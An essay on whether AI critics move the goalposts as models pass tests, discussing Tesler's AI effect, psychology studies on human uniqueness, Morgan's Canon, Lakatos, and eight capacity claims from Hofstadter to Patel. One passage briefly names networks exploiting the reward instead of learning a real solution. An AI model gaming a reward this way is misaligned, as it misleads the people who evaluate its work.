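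Finally, a critic may have called passing a test necessary but never sufficient. A learner driver must show she can read a number plate from a distance. If the examiner then asks her to drive, he isn't moving the goalposts, because nobody said that good eyesight was enough. When o3 did well on the first ARC test, Chollet repeated that passing it wouldn't make a system an AGI.

A critic who argues that models lack a capacity because they fail a test loses that argument when the models pass it. The models may still lack the capacity, but the critic needs other evidence for that claim.

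### The AI effect

Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the suspicion that critics move the goalposts. People usually quote him as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but on the *CV* page of his website, Tesler says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The misquotation is about what belongs to a field of research. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's practical successes, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Speech recognition, for instance, became ordinary engineering. A success can be reclassified in this way without any bias against machines.

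Tesler explained his original line by saying that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique to us, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. McCorduck also wrote that people stopped treating a problem as evidence of intelligence once a program had solved it.

But it is hard to distinguish this bias from learning by looking at history. After Deep Blue won, people would have stopped believing that chess requires general intelligence whether they were protecting their self-image or had looked at how the program worked. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment by telling people that AI is advancing, without giving them any reason to distrust a test, and seeing whether their view of humanity changes.

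### An article about AI and an article about trees

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin did this at Stanford in five studies with 5,111 people, published in 2023. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes the main steps:

1. Santoro and Monin listed 20 human traits. They considered ten of them shared with AI, including using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. They considered the other ten distinctive of people, including having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love.
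2. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Humans came out ahead on all 20 traits, by a little on the shared ones and by a lot on the distinctive ones.
3. About 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees.
4. These readers rated how essential each trait is to being human.

People rated the distinctive traits as more essential if they had read about AI than if they had read about trees. In another experiment, just telling participants that AI was improving had the same effect.

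Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the traits that AI shares, but participants who read about AI thought logic just as essential to being human as the others did. Tesler's line implies that people disown whatever machines can do, but these participants only put more weight on what they thought machines still lacked.

The result has other limits as evidence about whether the goalposts were moved. Participants were asked what is essential to being *human*, and someone can think love is more essential than logic and still think a program that uses logic is intelligent. Reading about AI may simply bring certain contrasts to mind, as a Briton who has been reading about Japan might describe Britain differently from one who has been reading about France. The participants were members of the public, not researchers defending a published claim. Santoro and Monin acknowledge in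 a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They ask whether people who now use such tools every day would still feel threatened.

### Studies since ChatGPT

Later studies address similar questions, but none described here repeats the experiment with the trees. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 920 people in China. Some participants read that robots can already think and act to a remarkable degree, with ChatGPT as an example. Others read that robots are still at an early stage, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example. Participants then rated abilities such as planning, communication and thought on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

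In the second experiment, these abilities averaged 4.85 after the impressive text and 5.27 after the unimpressive one. Capacities such as having desires and emotions averaged 6.12 and 6.19, which isn't a significant difference. So people downgraded the threatened abilities but not the others, the opposite of what Santoro and Monin found.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the conflict. The earlier work used abilities that people have long shared with machines, such as computation, so people may not have rated them highly to begin with. It also compared people who read about AI with people who didn't, whereas everyone in this experiment read about robots, which may have made feelings seem important to both groups.

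The scale Xu and colleagues used may also explain part of the effect. Someone who learns that robots can plan may decide that planning is essential to robots and move their answer towards the robot end of the scale, while still thinking planning just as essential to people. The researchers also measured whether participants felt that the line between humans and machines was blurring. In the second experiment, this feeling accounted for only about a fifth of the effect, so the result doesn't show that a wish to protect human uniqueness explains most of it.

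Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about minds before and after showing them a language model's answers. Afterwards, participants rated their own capacities to act and feel more highly, but considered those capacities less unique to humans. The study had only 133 participants, according to a summary by the developmental psychologist pilyoung. Still, people who simply wanted to keep humans separate from machines wouldn't have come to see these capacities as less unique to humans.

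Most people still see feeling as something that separates them from language models. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated various AI systems, animals and objects, and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people who do see a humanlike mind in a machine come to judge real people as less human, and may treat them worse.

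Learning about AI evidently changes how people describe humanity, but the direction of the change depends on the question and the comparison. Even a clear bias wouldn't show that a particular critic is wrong, because someone who rejects a test out of hurt pride may still be right that the test is bad.

### Comparing machines with an ideal person

Psychologists who study animals have faced a similar problem for more than a century. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's Canon, against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. The rule guards against giving animals too much credit. Buckner argues in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* that it does not prevent the opposite mistake, anthropofabulation, in which we judge other minds against an exaggerated view of our own.

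For example, a sceptic may say that a chimpanzee that follows another's gaze has only learned a habit, while assuming that people who do the same are reasoning about what others can see. But people may often be following a habit too. Buckner recommends the philosopher David Hume's principle that when people and animals do the same thing, we should try to explain it in the same way.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* says that researchers have been very sceptical about machines' performance but have hardly questioned how they choose and score the human equivalent. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner looks for this bias in four complaints about neural networks: that they need too much data, break easily, can't be understood from outside, and exploit the reward instead of learning a real solution. These complaints sometimes apply to people too. Shoppers who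 chose between identical pairs of stockings and said they had picked the best quality didn't understand their own choices. Pupils who added up the sheep and goats on a ship to get the captain's age had learned how to satisfy a teacher.

Monin makes a point similar to Simmons's. He says people dismiss each advance as "just mimicry and pattern matching" and forget that humans also learn by imitation.

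Anthropofabulation, or setting the standard for a capacity above what people can do, differs from moving the goalposts because a critic can set the standard that high from the start and never change it.

### How to judge a revised claim

Three questions help to separate a justified revision from an evasion:

- Was the reason for it available before the machine passed?
- Do people pass the new test?
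- Does the revised claim predict anything new?

Publication dates can often show whether an objection was made before or after models passed a test. But so many people have written about machines that almost any objection was in print somewhere before critics needed it. An early objection is therefore better evidence that a critic hasn't moved the goalposts if that same critic made it.

Buckner's argument counts against tests that most people would fail, such as writing out a thousand Tower of Hanoi moves, and tests that only a few exceptional people would pass, such as inventing a new geometry.

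The question about predictions comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He argued around 1970 that when a theory's prediction fails, scientists usually keep the core of the theory and change some other assumption, and that this can be reasonable. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. From this they worked out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with a different theory of gravity.

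Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its new versions predict new facts and at least some of these predictions come true. He called it degenerating if its defenders only adjust it to fit facts that are already known.

The core of a capacity claim is that models lack some capacity, but the claim also assumes that a particular test reveals it. A critic may keep the core and change the test, but should then say where models will fail next, specifically enough to be wrong. Chen and colleagues complained in *Nature* about hypotheses that retreat after every new success by a model. By Lakatos's standard, retreating is acceptable if the critic predicts new failures that others wouldn't have expected, and some of them occur.

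### Eight claims

The table applies the question about timing to eight claims from earlier sections. Most were chosen because they named a test that a machine could pass, so the proportions don't show how critics behave in general. Searle and Seth, for example, never named such a test, so neither has had to change one.

| Who, when and what | Test | When machines passed | Response | Reason available before the pass? |
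|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter, 1979: beating everyone at chess takes general intelligence | Beating the best players | 1997 | Withdrawn; he also gave up wider doubts by 2023 | None needed |
| Levesque, 2011: resolving ambiguous pronouns takes thought | Winograd schemas | 2019 | Revised with a reason: colleagues accepted the result but said the puzzles were easier than common sense | Only partly |
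| Lake and Baroni, 2018: networks can't reuse a new word as people do | "Jump twice" | 2022–2023 | Withdrawn in effect: they trained a network that could | None needed |
| Chollet, 2019: trained skill won't carry over to unfamiliar puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Replaced with harder tests | Yes |
| Kambhampati's group, 2022–2024: language models can't plan | Blocksworld and other formal planning tasks | Ordinary Blocksworld in 2024, harder tasks in 2025–2026 | Revised: they first called reasoning models a different kind of system, then better guessers | Partly |
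| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023: models learn impossible languages just as easily | Training on altered languages | 2024, for GPT-2 | Revised by other critics: learning any impossible language is enough | Partly |
| Ullman, 2023: models don't robustly understand beliefs | Small changes to stories | Mostly, by 2026 | Revised with a reason: he accepted that the stories also test other abilities | Yes, in 2025 |
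| Patel, 2025: models don't get better at a job as employees do | No fixed test | Not by late 2026 | Nothing to revise | None needed |

Some critics have made concessions. Hofstadter said his core beliefs had collapsed, and Lake and Baroni helped refute the claim that networks can't be systematic. Marcus conceded much less, but he called GPT-6 Astra a genuine advance on the day it came out.

Chollet's new tests are the best example of a justified replacement. He and his colleagues gave their reasons for ARC-AGI-2 before o3 passed ARC-AGI-1, and ordinary people could solve the new puzzles. The prediction that models would fail ARC-AGI-2 also held at first, since o3 did very badly on it. ARC-AGI-3 had a similar start. But such predictions have held for less time with each version: about five years for ARC-AGI-1, about eleven months for ARC-AGI-2 and about six months for ARC-AGI-3.

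Ullman's original test used altered stories that people often got wrong too, which counts against the test. He did the reverse of moving the goalposts in 2025, when he accepted much of the case against such stories and so corrected a test that critics had been using successfully against models.

Levesque's colleagues hadn't said in 2011 that a machine might solve the puzzles without common sense, but they publicly accepted that machines had solved them and that the test was no longer valid. Their revised claim, that models still lack common sense, is hard to assess because it doesn't predict which questions models will get wrong.

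The defence of Chomsky's claim mostly consists of replacing "equal facility" with a weaker claim that the evidence supports. His argument about how children learn needs only the weaker claim.

Kambhampati's revision comes closest to moving the goalposts, because his group treated reasoning models as an exception only after o1 had solved most of the ordinary Blocksworld problems. Reasoning models are still language models, though the group's earlier argument about computation time gave it some basis for making an exception.

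Their newer account makes two predictions. If training stores the results of many checked attempts, models should do best on problems that a program can check, and they should fail when a problem needs more steps than they can follow. To test the second prediction, researchers have to state that limit before running the models. Otherwise any failure would seem to confirm the account, and any success could be explained by saying the limit was higher.

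Patel's prediction of failure has held so far, but only for about a year and a half. It also has no fixed test, so people can argue about whether a model that keeps good notes has learned its job. Boden predicted in 1998 that evaluating ideas would be harder for AI than generating them, and that prediction has held for much longer.

### Raising and lowering the bar for AGI

In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the author says that most people in 1995 would have considered today's systems as intelligent as humans, or perhaps more so. He may be right about their first impression. But someone from 1995 who worked with a model for a month would also notice having to tell it the same things again, and might reasonably change their mind.

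The article also suggests that the idea of AGI emerged because people kept raising the standard after successes such as Deep Blue's. The dates don't support this very well. Gubrud used the term in 1997, the year Deep Blue won, but he was writing about nanotechnology and international security. The demand for breadth is much older, since Turing's list of things machines supposedly couldn't do already included showing as much diversity of behaviour as a man.

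Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the opposite charge, that people who announce AGI have lowered the standard for it. The same definition of moving the goalposts should apply to this charge, so it holds only if someone set a standard and then replaced it with a lower one. Easier and harder definitions of AGI have existed side by side for decades, so the existence of an easy one doesn't show that anyone did so.

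OpenAI is the most obvious candidate for having moved the goalposts, because its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by a profit of $100 billion instead of the standard in its charter. Profit is a strange measure of AGI, since a company could earn that much from a narrow product or earn less from a brilliant one. But the profit target isn't clearly lower than the charter's standard, and a contract needs something that accountants can check. Brockman's remark about Astra is closer to a lowered standard, because nobody has shown that the model meets the charter's standard, but he was only guessing how others would see it.

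Both sides have something to gain. Developers can attract customers and investors by suggesting that AGI is near. OpenAI also had a contract with Microsoft that made an early declaration that AGI had been reached valuable. The revised agreement reduced what Microsoft would lose, since Scientific American reports that it gave Microsoft rights to models made after AGI until 2032. Critics get invitations and readers as long as their criticism seems relevant, and some sell or study a rival approach. An organisation that runs a benchmark needs one that models haven't beaten. People who are paid for their reasoning may also prefer to think that a machine's reasoning isn't real.

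These interests are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't make it false. A claim is also more credible when it goes against the interests of the person making it. Chollet called o3's result a breakthrough even though he had a benchmark to defend, and Lindsey reported that the best Claude model missed about four out of five injected thoughts even though he works for the company that makes Claude.
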